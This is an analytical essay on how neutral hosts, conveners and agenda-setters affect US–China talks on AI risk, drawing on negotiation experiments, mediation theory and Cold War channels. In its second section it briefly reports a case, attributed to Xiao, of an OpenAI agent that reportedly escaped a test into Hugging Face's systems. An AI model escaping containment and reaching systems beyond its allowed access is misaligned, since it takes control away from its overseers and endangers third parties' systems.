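# Neutral hosts and third-party conveners in US–China talks on AI risk

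## Who holds these talks, and why China suspects the agenda

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given moment, so a model at the frontier in 2024 may be well behind it in 2026. American and Chinese companies build most of these models. Academics and former officials from the two countries began meeting in 2019 to discuss what might go wrong with them, and the two governments held their first official talks on the subject in 2024. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), and AI came up each time.

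Loss of control, one of four dangers that recur in these conversations, means that an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set and they cannot easily stop it. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes a recent case in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during a test into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain it. Xiao Qian is deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing and has long taken part in unofficial talks with Americans.

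Officials most readily raise the danger of AI-enabled cyberattacks. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* lists hospitals, dams, electricity grids and air traffic control among the possible targets. Another danger is biological misuse, in which somebody, most likely a terrorist group, uses a model to help make a pathogen. R. David Edelman, a former US official, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that he had heard this worry from Chinese counterparts too. Both governments are fairly comfortable discussing these subjects because the culprit is usually a third party.

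Military use is a less comfortable subject. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes an exercise in which American and Chinese experts played out an incident between "Green-Land" and "Blue-Land". A faulty algorithm causes one country's weapon to hit the other's plane, killing the pilot. The players soon recognised that neither side would believe it was an accident.

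### Tracks and roles

Diplomats classify these talks by who takes part. In Track 1, serving officials speak for their governments. Mid-level officials from the two countries met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for the first such talks on AI risk, according to RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies. After a Track 1 meeting, each government usually publishes its own account, called a readout, so the officials are also speaking to an audience at home. The current Track 1 channel is the China–US AI Dialogue, which the two presidents agreed on in September 2026. The White House prefers the term "super intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

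In Track 2 talks, experts, scientists and former officials meet, and governments can disown anything they say. One such group met in Thailand at about the same time as the officials met in Geneva. Its American members included Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. The American team met Pentagon officials before leaving and planned to meet them again afterwards. An anonymous former official in the group told DefenseScoop that reporting back often amounts to a "debrief over a beer" with old colleagues. The former official assumed that someone at every meeting was collecting intelligence on the Americans, but did not mind, because messages reach the Chinese government faster that way. The same person doubted that AI would have reached the presidents' agenda in November 2023 without Track 2. That may well be right, but the former official takes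 part in Track 2 and so has an interest in crediting it.

Track 1.5 talks sit between the two, with serving officials taking part in a personal capacity alongside outsiders. On 25 August 2026 the International Department of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee and the Asia Society, an American nonprofit, held the third round of a Track 1.5 dialogue in Beijing. About 40 people attended, and the agenda covered AI, trade, healthcare and food security. Liu Haixing, the head of the International Department, delivered the keynote, so "personal capacity" is a slightly loose description here. The American delegation may not have included any government officials. Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026) reported officials from both countries, whereas Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026) mentioned officials only on the Chinese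 side and described the Americans as "strategic and business community figures".

The track describes who takes part in the talks, but not who arranged them. Five roles in the arrangements are easy to confuse. The venue is the place, and the host is the government or body on whose territory or premises people meet. The convener invites them and runs the meeting, the funder pays for it, and the agenda-setter decides what they discuss. The convener normally sets the agenda, but someone else can.

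The ninth meeting of the Track 2 dialogue between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Xiao's center at Tsinghua took place in Munich on 18 February 2024. Germany was the host only in the sense that Munich is on German territory. Brookings and Tsinghua convened the meeting, and two philanthropic bodies, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, funded the series. The participants worked on the first six terms of a shared glossary, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". The glossary was the two teams' own project, so in this case the conveners also set the agenda. It is easy to imagine the two governments supplying the list of terms instead, in which case five different parties would have filled the five roles.

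Moving a meeting to a third country changes the venue and the host, but the convener, funder and agenda-setter can stay the same. A Chinese participant who distrusts whoever wrote the agenda has no obvious reason to trust it more because the meeting is in Switzerland. One side can also shape the agenda of a meeting on the other side's soil. Nine days before the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in New York what he expected the two governments to discuss at the meeting, including methods for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. Xiao had complained in September that the Chinese government "has yet to articulate publicly a clear agenda" for the dialogue and had therefore left many of the proposed items to the Americans.

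### The suspicion of containment

Containment suspicion is the belief, among Chinese officials and experts, that AI safety proposals are meant to slow China's development. American chip policy has done much to strengthen it. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it made refusal the default for much of this trade. Companies train frontier models on thousands of these chips, so the rules affected China's ability to build any frontier model, including civilian ones, although the American government justified them on military grounds.

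The department tightened the rules a year later. In January 2026 it said it would consider licences for certain advanced chips case by case, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). In the same article, Chen Jing, vice president of a Beijing research institute, warned that chip controls and investment scrutiny could raise costs and split supply chains. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that new restrictions, on remote access to chips, came three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen.

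Chinese officials use stock phrases to criticise the US approach to AI. In its readout of the Geneva talks, the Chinese government said it had taken a "stern stance on the US restrictions and pressure" in AI, in the translation RSIS quotes. The Chinese word translated as "pressure" is *dǎyā*, which translators often render as "suppression". In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that authoritarian regimes had used AI for surveillance and propaganda. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that China opposed "drawing ideological lines, the generalization of national security concept" and the politicising of technology, according to The Nation's *China urges against drawing ‘ideological lines’ in AI development*. By "generalization" he meant stretching national security to cover ordinary commerce. The Commerce Ministry has used harsher terms, including "AI hegemonism".

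Those complaints are about trade, but an episode in September 2026 shows how Chinese commentators connect them to AI safety. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay that called for slower AI development worldwide. He also asked the US government to keep restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China to preserve the American lead, as the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026) reported. *Targeting China’s AI*, a commentary in the state-run Global Times, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and read the two requests as a single plan to cut off China's supplies, let the gap widen, and only then negotiate a slowdown.

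If one country's developers are a year ahead and both countries agree to stop making their models more capable, the gap stays at a year. If the country behind also faces limits on chips, the agreement removes its remaining way to catch up, which is getting more out of the chips it has. A safety rule with identical terms for both countries could therefore keep China in second place, even if everyone involved acted in good faith.

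A commentary in a state newspaper is poor evidence of what Chinese scientists think in private, but this one was responding to a real text. Amodei had asked for the restrictions, even as he wrote that global pacing would need China's cooperation, and a day later Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described China's difficulty more calmly. If the United States wants to cooperate on safety while it restricts China's access to computing power, she asked in the Los Angeles Times, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Her question is about policy, so it would be no easier to answer in Geneva or Singapore than in Washington.

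Chinese officials also have a tactical reason to voice suspicion. At Geneva, the Chinese representatives tried to get the United States to reverse its limits on technology transfer, according to China-US Focus. A grievance raised in talks is partly a bargaining position, and a delegation might press it whatever its members privately believed about American motives.

Chinese experts don't treat AI risk as an American invention, either. Xiao objects that Washington "increasingly treats China's frontier AI development as a strategic threat", and cites sanctions and export controls as proof, but most of her essay is about the risks themselves. She worries that one government might mistake a false warning, or an unintended cyber operation by an AI system, for an attack by the other, and retaliate because it has little time and even less trust. This would endanger China whether or not it led in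 AI. Xiao wants the relevant agencies on both sides to name emergency contacts now.

The Chinese state also has its own reasons. The head of the Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system for managing AI security risks. Xi spent a quarter of his speech at Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026 on AI safety. In it, he asked countries to "ensure that AI is always under human control", and he made the same point to Trump in Shenzhen.

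### What a neutral host might change

Chinese suspicion is directed at particular proposals and the people who make them, much more than at the idea that AI is dangerous. A neutral host might weaken this suspicion, or it might only make a meeting easier to hold. The venue could affect whether a meeting happens, who comes, what they agree, or what they believe about each other's motives. Only a change in those beliefs would count as weaker suspicion, and it is the hardest of these effects to observe. While attendance lists and joint texts are often public, there is seldom a public record of what delegates privately thought.

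Xiao gives some reason to expect the more modest answer. She calls meetings in third countries "essential for frank dialogue" because attendees should not have to fear political or regulatory trouble for themselves and their employers, or difficulty with later travel. To build confidence between the governments, she asks instead for no fresh sanctions just before a dialogue, less talk of rivalry, and room for sustained technical work. A neutral city might provide the last of these, but not the first two. Xiao is one scholar, and others may disagree.

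Talks may also be possible without much trust. Edelman told Brookings that the dialogue with Tsinghua had rested for seven years on "mutual interest" instead. If he is right, a neutral host could be useful without changing anyone's mind about American motives.

### Main meetings, 2019 to November 2026

Unofficial talks came first. The dialogue with Tsinghua dates from October 2019, according to Brookings (2025). Other series followed, including the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western scientists. A separate Track 2 dialogue on the digital economy, covering AI and semiconductors, reached its eighth round in 2025, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025).

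- October 2019 onwards, various neutral countries: Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, Track 2
- October 2023, Ditchley Park, England: International Dialogues on AI Safety, Track 2
- 1–2 November 2023, Bletchley Park, England: AI Safety Summit, Track 1 (multilateral)
- 15 November 2023, Woodside, California: Joe Biden and Xi, Track 1
- 18 February 2024, Munich: Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, Track 2
- March 2024, Beijing: International Dialogues on AI Safety, Track 2
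- 14 May 2024, Geneva: government talks on AI, Track 1
- May 2024, Thailand: experts' dialogue on military AI, Track 2
- 13 June 2024, Beijing: second China–US Track 1.5 Dialogue, Track 1.5
- September 2024, Venice: International Dialogues on AI Safety, Track 2
- 16 November 2024, Lima: Biden and Xi, Track 1
- 10–11 February 2025, Paris: AI Action Summit, Track 1 (multilateral)
- July 2025, Shanghai: International Dialogues on AI Safety, Track 2
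- 28–31 October 2025, Beijing: digital economy dialogue, Track 2
- May 2026, Beijing: Trump and Xi, Track 1
- 25 August 2026, Beijing: third China–US Track 1.5 Dialogue, Track 1.5
- September 2026, Washington: Trump and Xi, Track 1
- 19 November 2026, Shenzhen: Trump and Xi, Track 1

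## How a neutral host could reduce suspicion, and when it should not

A neutral host could remove practical obstacles by letting people who can't or won't meet in Washington or Beijing meet somewhere else on equal terms. It could also change what Chinese participants believe about why the Americans want to talk. A delegation can find the arrangements fair and still go home convinced that the agenda was meant to slow China down. These two effects are easy to confuse because a smooth meeting in a neutral city feels like progress on both.

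Sometimes that conviction will be correct. If a proposal really is meant to hold China back, a venue that put the Chinese participants at ease would only mislead them. So it matters how much participants can reasonably infer from the choice of venue, as well as how much they do infer.

### Practical obstacles

People like to negotiate at home partly because they control the room, the seating and the logistics, according to *Negotiation Logistics*, a guide from Harvard's Program on Negotiation. In talks between governments there is more to control, such as who speaks first, how many aides may sit in and who stands where in the photograph. A third country can settle all of this by treating the two delegations identically.

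A trip to the other side's capital can signal commitment and goodwill, but critics at home may see it as weakness. Bland and Ross (2008), in *Relational Barriers*, drew on their work with people in Northern Ireland and in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. They concluded that the weaker party in an unequal conflict is especially unwilling to accept an agreement if it finds the process humiliating. It may respond coolly even to a concession that would leave it better off. China is hardly weak, but the United States grants or refuses the licences for advanced chips. Meeting in a neutral city would keep a Chinese delegation from appearing to have been summoned to Washington, but the United States would still control the licences.

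Visas are perhaps a more common problem. A Chinese scientist needs an American visa to attend a meeting in California, and an American usually needs a Chinese one to attend a meeting in Beijing. Either government can block the other side's participants by refusing or delaying their visas. Neither can do this when the meeting is in a third country, although the host government can, and each government can still stop its own citizens from going. Xiao's worry about participants' later travel is a related problem.

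Delegations also need to talk privately with their capitals. When the Americans visit Beijing, they have their embassy's secure rooms, while the Chinese have their own ministries nearby. In a third country, both sides depend on their embassies. The host's intelligence service or others may still be listening, so meeting there does more to equalize the two sides' positions than to protect their conversations.

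A third country helps keep a meeting secret mainly because it gives people another reason to be there. Officials and professors regularly go to Geneva and Singapore for conferences, whereas a senior American who lands in Beijing attracts reporters. Deniability, which is a government's ability to say that it sent nobody even if outsiders learn of the meeting, depends much more on who attends than on where they meet. A government could deny sending anyone to a Track 2 meeting even if it were held in Beijing, but it could not deny a meeting between two serving ministers in Geneva.

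This kind of help does not require the delegates to trust one another, and it is close to what diplomats, particularly the Swiss, call good offices.

### Experiments on place

Location can also affect how well each side does in the talks. Salacuse (2013), in *Your Place or Mine?*, calls the choice of site an "important tactical decision", and some experimental evidence supports this. Brown and Baer (2011), in *Location in negotiation*, ran three studies of bargaining in an office. The bargaining was distributive, meaning that one person's gain was the other's loss.

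To make some participants feel at home in a room they had never seen, the researchers had these "residents" write their names on a board outside the office, choose a chair, put up posters and postcards, fill in a schedule on a whiteboard and keep the key, according to the consultancy Influence at Work. The researchers told the "visitors", who waited elsewhere, that they would be negotiating in the other person's office. Residents did better than visitors. Baer, who taught at Olin Business School, said in a 2011 press release from the school that the home party got between 60% and 160% more value.

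In a neutral condition, the researchers led a participant to believe that the other person had no permanent claim to the office and had only arrived a little earlier, according to *Playing hardball in negotiations*, WashU's own account. Residents did better than these neutral participants, who did better than visitors, so the difference seems to come from both an advantage to being at home and a disadvantage to being a guest. Brown and Baer traced part of the effect to confidence and found that an exercise to raise visitors' confidence beforehand could help overcome it.

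If this carries over to governments, a delegation that would otherwise have to visit its rival has a good reason to ask for a neutral venue. But the effect may be smaller for experienced diplomats, who already have staff, instructions and presumably some confidence.

The neutral office also belonged to neither person and had no host. The researchers measured who got the better deal, not what either person believed about the other's motives.

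### Experiments on authorship

When Chinese commentators read an American safety proposal as a plan for containment, their reaction resembles reactive devaluation, the tendency to rate a proposal lower because the other side made it. The psychologist Lee Ross discusses this tendency in his chapter "Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution" (Ross, 1995).

In the best-known experiment, Ross, Constance Stillinger and their colleagues described a plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons to pedestrians in California in the 1980s. They told some people that the plan came from Ronald Reagan, others that it came from Mikhail Gorbachev, and others that it came from neutral analysts. Among those told it was Reagan's, 90% said it would favour the United States or treat the two sides evenly, compared with 80% of those told it came from neutral analysts and 44% of those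 told it was Gorbachev's.

Naming neutral analysts as the authors therefore recovered 36 of the 46 percentage points between the results for Reagan's name and Gorbachev's. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a third party to draft an agenda on AI, but the pedestrians knew only that the analysts were described as neutral, whereas a Chinese participant can look up who the drafters are, where they used to work and who pays them.

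Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, found the same tendency in a live conflict. In their first study, they showed Israeli Jews a real peace plan that Israelis had written. Those who believed it came from the Palestinians rated it less favourably than those who believed it came from their own government. In a second study, both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs rated a Palestinian plan lower when the researchers attributed it to the other side.

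The second study also found that Jewish "hawks" thought a proposal from the dovish Israeli government of the time was relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, while "doves" did not. Chinese participants are probably no more uniform. A computer scientist who has worked with Americans for years and an official who handles export controls may react quite differently to the same document.

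A third study looked at how people interpret the terms of a proposal. "Testing advanced models before release", one of the subjects Bessent raised before Shenzhen, could mean exchanging test methods or letting Americans inspect Chinese models. A reader who already suspects that the US wants to contain China will probably assume the second meaning.

In all of this work, the researchers varied the proposal's supposed author but not the meeting place. The results are a reason to care about who drafts the agenda, but they give almost no support to the idea that an American draft becomes more acceptable when it is discussed in Geneva. Mnookin (1993), in *Why Negotiations Fail*, suggests that neutral third parties might help overcome reactive devaluation. The obvious way is to present a proposal as their own, which a host that only provides the building does not do.

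The two sides may also stop seeing a host as neutral once it tries to reduce suspicion. Bland and Ross observe that each side in a conflict expects objective outsiders to agree with it, and treats disagreement as a sign of hostile bias. China might therefore see a third party that drafts an agenda as neutral only until the agenda includes something China dislikes.

### Kydd's two models of mediation

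The political scientist Andrew Kydd used game theory to work out when the parties to a dispute should believe a third party. His two models reach nearly opposite conclusions about bias, so both supporters and opponents of neutral mediators can cite his work.

*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2003) models resolve, or how willing a country is to fight rather than accept a bad deal. Two countries are dividing something worth 1. In Kydd's example, country A holds 0.6 and is content, and country B holds the other 0.4. If they fought, B would win with a probability of 0.6, so fighting is worth 0.6 to B minus its costs. Only B knows those costs, which could be anything from 0 to 0.4. If they are below 0.2, B would rather fight than keep its present share. A thinks there is an even chance of this.

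The mediator now gets a hint about B's resolve that is right 60% of the time, and sends A a message. A then makes an offer. It offers more if it believes B is likely to fight, up to the 0.6 that would satisfy even the most determined B, and less or nothing extra if it believes B is bluffing. Finally, B accepts or fights.

A larger offer from A makes conflict less likely, however willing B is to fight. A mediator who cares only about avoiding conflict therefore has a reason to tell A that B will fight, even when the mediator's information suggests otherwise. A knows this, so it ignores the warning. A will believe the warning only if the mediator is biased enough towards A to dislike seeing it give things away as well, because such a mediator would have told A to hold firm if B had looked weak. A mediator with too much bias also lacks credibility, because it would advise A to concede nothing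 even when A itself would want to concede.

Kydd's examples come from wars. In 1982 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, correctly warned Argentina that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands, but he sympathised with the British and the Argentine leader did not believe him. In 1999 Viktor Chernomyrdin, an envoy from Russia, which was friendly to Serbia, helped persuade Slobodan Milošević to accept NATO's terms. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2002), an earlier version of the paper, argued that NATO wanted a mediator biased against it because Serbia would believe one. By this logic, an American government that wanted Beijing to believe a warning might do better to send it through one of China's friends than through Switzerland.

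Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues examined disputes from 1816 to 2001 and found statistical support for Kydd's argument about bias, but they also describe ways in which unbiased mediators can become credible. For example, they found that mediation succeeded more often when the mediator was a democracy and when the disputants belonged to more of the same international organisations.

Kydd (2006) turned from resolve to trust, which is closer to the problem of containment suspicion. The working version, *The Honest Broker* (Kydd 2005), models two players who each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets a payoff that the other player cannot observe, and the cooperator suffers a loss. A player is untrustworthy if it gains more from cheating than from cooperating, and trustworthy otherwise.

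Even a trustworthy player may defect out of fear. Suppose its payoff is -1 if it is cheated and 0.5 if it cheats. It should cooperate only if it thinks the other player is at least two-thirds likely to cooperate too. A mediator who knows something about both players' past behavior could raise that estimate above two-thirds by vouching for them.

But the players have to consider when the mediator would refuse to vouch for one of them. A mediator that only wants cooperation will vouch for everybody, and one that favours a particular player will vouch for that player regardless of the evidence, because it doesn't mind if the other gets cheated. Kydd finds that in a single round both players can believe the mediator only if it is "exploitation averse", meaning that it would rather see no deal than see either of them exploited. In a dispute between states, such a mediator cares about the issue,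 prefers a moderate settlement and does not consider conflict so harmful that it would say anything to prevent it. If the mediator expects to be used again, its wish to keep a reputation for honesty can make up for limited bias or indifference.

The models reach different conclusions about bias because they consider different messages. A warning that the other side will fight unless you concede is believable from a friend. An assurance that the other side will keep its word has to be believable to both sides, so it must come from someone who would mind if either were cheated. In a single round, neither message is believable from a third party that only wants the talks to succeed, which is awkward for hosts because they often present themselves that way.

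Kydd's 2003 and 2006 models do not cover a host that only provides a room. In both, the mediator has information about the parties and passes it on, and the question is whether the listener should believe it. The host of a conference centre may know nothing about American intentions and tell the Chinese delegation nothing about them, so there is no message for its neutrality to make credible. Kydd says that the 2003 model isolates one of the many roles mediators play. The 2006 model would apply if Singapore's foreign minister privately assured the Chinese delegates that the Americans were sincere. The delegates should then ask whether Singapore would have warned them if it had thought otherwise.

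### What a participant should conclude from the venue

When the people who proposed the talks agree to a venue, their agreement might still be evidence about their motives, even if nobody says anything. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often sincere proposers agree to it than insincere ones. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

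Suppose a Chinese participant thinks there is a 60% chance that an American agenda serves containment. Out of 100 such agendas, 60 would come from insincere proposers and 40 from sincere ones. Suppose also that 90% of sincere proposers and 80% of insincere ones would accept a neutral venue. Then 36 sincere proposers and 48 insincere ones would accept. After learning that this proposer has accepted, the participant should lower the estimated chance that the agenda serves containment only slightly, from 60% to about 57% (48 out of 84).

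Now suppose the proposer accepts a neutral venue and also gives up control of the agenda. Perhaps 70% of sincere proposers would agree to both, but only 20% of insincere ones. This gives 28 sincere and 12 insincere acceptances, so the chance of containment falls to 12 out of 40, or 30%.

The difference comes from how much each concession would hinder someone with bad intentions. A proposer who wanted to freeze Chinese AI development while keeping the chip controls could pursue this almost as well in Geneva as in Washington. Brown and Baer's results suggest that giving up home ground is a disadvantage, but it is a small one compared with losing control of the agenda. The plan would be harder to carry out if Chinese participants could add chip controls to the agenda or remove a proposal that would bind only the country that is behind. Some real dialogues share control of the agenda in this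 way. Kydd draws the same distinction in general terms between cheap talk, which carries no direct penalty for the speaker, and costly signals.

On these numbers, a neutral city alone should not reduce a participant's suspicion by much, and a drop from 60% to 30% would be a mistake. Some reactive devaluation is also reasonable. Whoever drafts a proposal usually knows best whom it will benefit, so its source is evidence, even if people give it too much weight.

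A proposer's refusal of a neutral venue would change the participant's suspicion more than acceptance would. Of the 100 proposers, 12 insincere and 4 sincere ones would refuse, so a refusal would raise the suspicion of insincerity from 60% to 75%. An American convener might therefore have good reason to accept a neutral venue, even though it will get little credit for doing so.

The result also depends on the starting point. Somebody who begins at 90% would fall only to 89% after the neutral venue, and to 72% after both concessions. A very suspicious participant might also think the offer to share the agenda was a trick, and that 60% of insincere proposers would make it rather than 20%. Starting from 60%, that participant would end at about 56%, barely lower than with the venue alone.

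A neutral venue could be stronger evidence of sincerity in unusual circumstances. If accepting it exposed an American official to serious political attack at home, or if the host insisted on terms that an insincere proposer would hate, fewer insincere proposers would agree. If 40% of them accepted instead of 80%, the belief that the proposer is insincere would fall from 60% to 40%. But most of that evidence would come from the political risk or the terms, and the city's neutrality would matter only because it led to them.

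### The four tests

Testing for any of the four effects that a venue might have requires a comparison with what would probably have happened elsewhere. The best comparison is between meetings with the same convener in different places. If a dialogue moves to a neutral city and gains a Chinese co-chair in the same year, any improvement might be due to the co-chair.

A neutral venue made a meeting possible if the two sides would not have met in the United States or China at about that time. Good evidence would be that a government turned down an invitation to its rival's territory and then accepted one to a third country. If the same people were visiting each other's capitals in the same months, the neutral venue was probably just convenient. A host's claim that it made the talks possible is weak evidence, because hosts want to believe it.

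Evidence that a neutral venue improved attendance would include a participant who came because of the location, such as a scientist who could not get a visa for the other country or an official whose superiors would not approve a trip there. Comparing guest lists from meetings in the same series can help, but people also miss meetings because they are ill or busy. A longer list is not enough if the additional guests have no influence on what their governments do.

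Agreement is easier to observe than trust, because there is often a text, but the venue may get credit it doesn't deserve. Officials may have settled a statement by telephone weeks before they met to announce it. A venue deserves credit only if it affected the terms or made an agreement possible, for instance because the host gave the delegations extra days to finish a draft. Agreement is also weak evidence of trust, since two governments can sign the same sentence for different reasons, and each may still believe that the other intends to cheat.

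Showing that a neutral host changed participants' beliefs would require evidence of what they thought about American motives before and after the meeting, and a reason to attribute the change to the venue. A friendly readout is not enough. Better evidence would be a candid interview or memoir, or a concession, such as a Chinese delegation accepting, with nothing in return, a proposal it had earlier called containment. The absence of such evidence does not prove that nobody's mind changed.

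## What neutral ground did in earlier US–China talks

Official talks on AI began only in 2024, so they offer few comparisons between venues. But American and Chinese officials have met in third countries since the 1950s to discuss prisoners, Taiwan and tariffs. Some of their disputes seem similar to current ones. In 1955, for example, China wanted to discuss an American trade embargo, while the Americans wanted to deal with security first.

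### Geneva and Warsaw, 1955–1970

The United States did not recognise the People's Republic of China in 1955, and neither country had an embassy in the other. That August, the American ambassador to Czechoslovakia, U. Alexis Johnson, began meeting the Chinese ambassador to Poland, Wang Bingnan, in Geneva. By February 1970 ambassadors of the two countries had held 136 meetings, 73 of them in Geneva and the rest in Warsaw, according to the U.S. State Department.

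The American and Chinese ambassadors met in Geneva because more junior officials had been talking there since an international conference in 1954. Switzerland mainly provided the venue. Washington sent its proposal for higher-level talks to Premier Zhou Enlai through the British mission in Beijing, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Sino-U.S. Ambassadorial Talks* credits both Britain and India with mediating.

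The talks first dealt with civilians. According to the Wilson Center, China had imprisoned about 40 Americans, and the United States was keeping roughly 175 Chinese scientists and students from leaving because their knowledge might damage American security. On 10 September, after six weeks, the ambassadors announced that each country's civilians were entitled to go home. Britain would help the Americans return, and India would help the Chinese.

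They reached this agreement without much trust. In a telegram in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, Beijing reprimanded Wang for failing to notice that the Americans had added the word "now" and the phrase "any such incident" to a draft.

The ambassadors never reached a second agreement. China proposed to discuss the embargo and a meeting of foreign ministers about Taiwan. The Americans would not discuss the embargo until both countries renounced force, a condition China rejected because it considered Taiwan a domestic matter. A January 1956 statement in People's China, *Chinese Foreign Ministry Statement on Sino-American Talks* (1956), complained that the two sides had not even begun to discuss the substance of China's two subjects. After 70 meetings, the U.S. State Department's *Despatch unnumbered from Geneva* said that China's attitude had placed "serious obstacles" in the way of better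 relations.

The Geneva talks broke down over rank. In late 1957 Washington moved Johnson to Bangkok and proposed to continue with someone more junior. China refused, and the talks lapsed. In July 1958 the United States chose its ambassador to Poland as its new negotiator. Wang was already serving there, and the talks resumed in Warsaw that September. Poland was a Soviet ally, but the two sides met there for more than 11 years, so neither government seems to have cared much about the host's neutrality.

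These talks are the clearest case of a venue making meetings possible. Without embassies or diplomatic recognition, the two governments could hardly have met regularly in Washington or Beijing. But Warsaw worked as well as Geneva. The venue had little effect on who came, since each government chose an ambassador already posted in Europe. The talks' only agreement was an exchange that both governments wanted, and its terms did not depend on Switzerland.

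There is no sign that the setting made either side less suspicious. At the 120th meeting, the Americans still named "Peiping's expansionist aims" (Peiping is an old name for Beijing) as the major problem in Asia, according to Cabot's report from Warsaw, *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State*. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's history still calls Johnson's transfer a "pretext" for downgrading the talks.

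The Wire China's *The Road to Beijing* (2021) recounts that Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser from 1969, dismissed the talks as "sterile". The Diplomat's *Back to Diplomacy* (2022) is more favorable, partly because preparing for each meeting made the State Department spend time trying to understand Chinese policy. How well the talks worked also depends on what the governments wanted from them. Johnson recalled that Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had told him to keep the talks going as long as possible, so Dulles would not have regarded a long deadlock as a complete failure.

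### The Pakistani channel, 1970–1971

At the last two Warsaw meetings, in early 1970, the Americans offered to send an envoy to Beijing and the Chinese said they would receive one. The American invasion of Cambodia that spring disrupted the contacts. In September Nixon told Kissinger to try again.

Kissinger tried several channels to China at once, according to Burr (2002), who edited a collection of the declassified documents. One was the Romanian government, and another was Jean Sainteny, an old friend with contacts at the Chinese embassy in Paris. The third was Yahya Khan, Pakistan's military ruler, whom Nixon met in October. Pakistan was an American ally and also friendly with China. Dawn's *Gastric diplomacy* describes Yahya as a go-between whom both sides trusted.

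The Pakistani route was slow. A message from Zhou reached the White House in December 1970, and Nixon's answer reached Beijing on 5 January 1971. Zhou did not reply until April. On 27 April Kissinger was about to try Sainteny again when the Pakistani ambassador arrived with the reply. Further messages in May and June settled the arrangements for Kissinger's visit to Beijing.

Pakistan also hid the journey. Kissinger went there on an official trip, and his hosts said he was unwell and resting at a hill station. The China Project's *Kissinger’s secret trip in 1971 that paved the way for U.S.-China relations* describes how they sent a decoy limousine to the hill station while Yahya's own driver took Kissinger to a military airfield. His staff kept three different calendars to keep up the story. From 9 to 11 July he was in Beijing, on China's home ground, during the Vietnam War and at a time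 when the two countries had no diplomatic relations.

Pakistan's help therefore affected who could come. An American ambassador could visit a Polish palace without attracting attention, but a president's closest adviser needed a friendly government to cover for him if he was to fly to Beijing in secret. It is less clear whether the meeting would have happened without that help. China had already agreed in Warsaw to receive an envoy, and Kissinger had other routes, so Pakistan may have affected when the meeting happened more than whether it did.

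Taiwan and the Soviet Union had much more to do with what the two sides agreed. In 1969 two Chinese marshals, worried about a clash with Moscow, proposed using "the card of the United States" against it. At his first meeting with Zhou, Kissinger said the United States was not advocating "two Chinas" and promised to withdraw two-thirds of its forces from Taiwan after the Vietnam War. Zhou then said for the first time that he was hopeful about diplomatic relations.

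This is unusually good evidence of a change in one side's expectations, because there is a record of what Zhou said and when. The change came directly after a concession on the subject that had blocked the ambassadors for 15 years. Yahya may have helped make Kissinger credible, but a friend's assurance could not have replaced the concession. Yahya did more than relay messages, since he added his own comments to at least one of Zhou's, and in Kydd's models a third party can affect beliefs only if it passes on information.

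### Anchorage, Zurich and the meetings that followed

In March 2021 the new Biden administration invited China's two most senior diplomats, Yang Jiechi and Wang Yi, to Anchorage, Alaska, which was on American soil but roughly on the way for both delegations. Secretary of State Antony Blinken and the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, opened by criticizing China's actions in Xinjiang, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Yang replied at length that the United States was not qualified to speak to China "from a position of strength". The opening remarks were meant to take a few minutes but went on for more than an hour in front of the cameras.

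Sullivan and Yang met again on 6 October in Zurich. They talked privately for about six hours and agreed in principle that Biden and Xi would meet by video before the end of the year. The presidents did so in November.

Much besides the venue had changed between the Anchorage and Zurich talks, so it is hard to credit Switzerland alone. Biden and Xi had spoken by telephone in September. Later that month the United States had reached a deal with Meng Wanzhou, a Huawei executive whom Canada had detained at American request, and she had flown home. The Zurich talks also had fewer principals and no televised opening. Just before the Anchorage talks, the Americans had announced sanctions on 24 Chinese and Hong Kong officials.

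Holding the talks in the US did make those sanctions slightly worse. Wang complained that this was no way to welcome guests, which he could not have said in Zurich. But the Chinese would surely have objected to the sanctions anywhere, and the Americans could have avoided the problem by delaying the sanctions.

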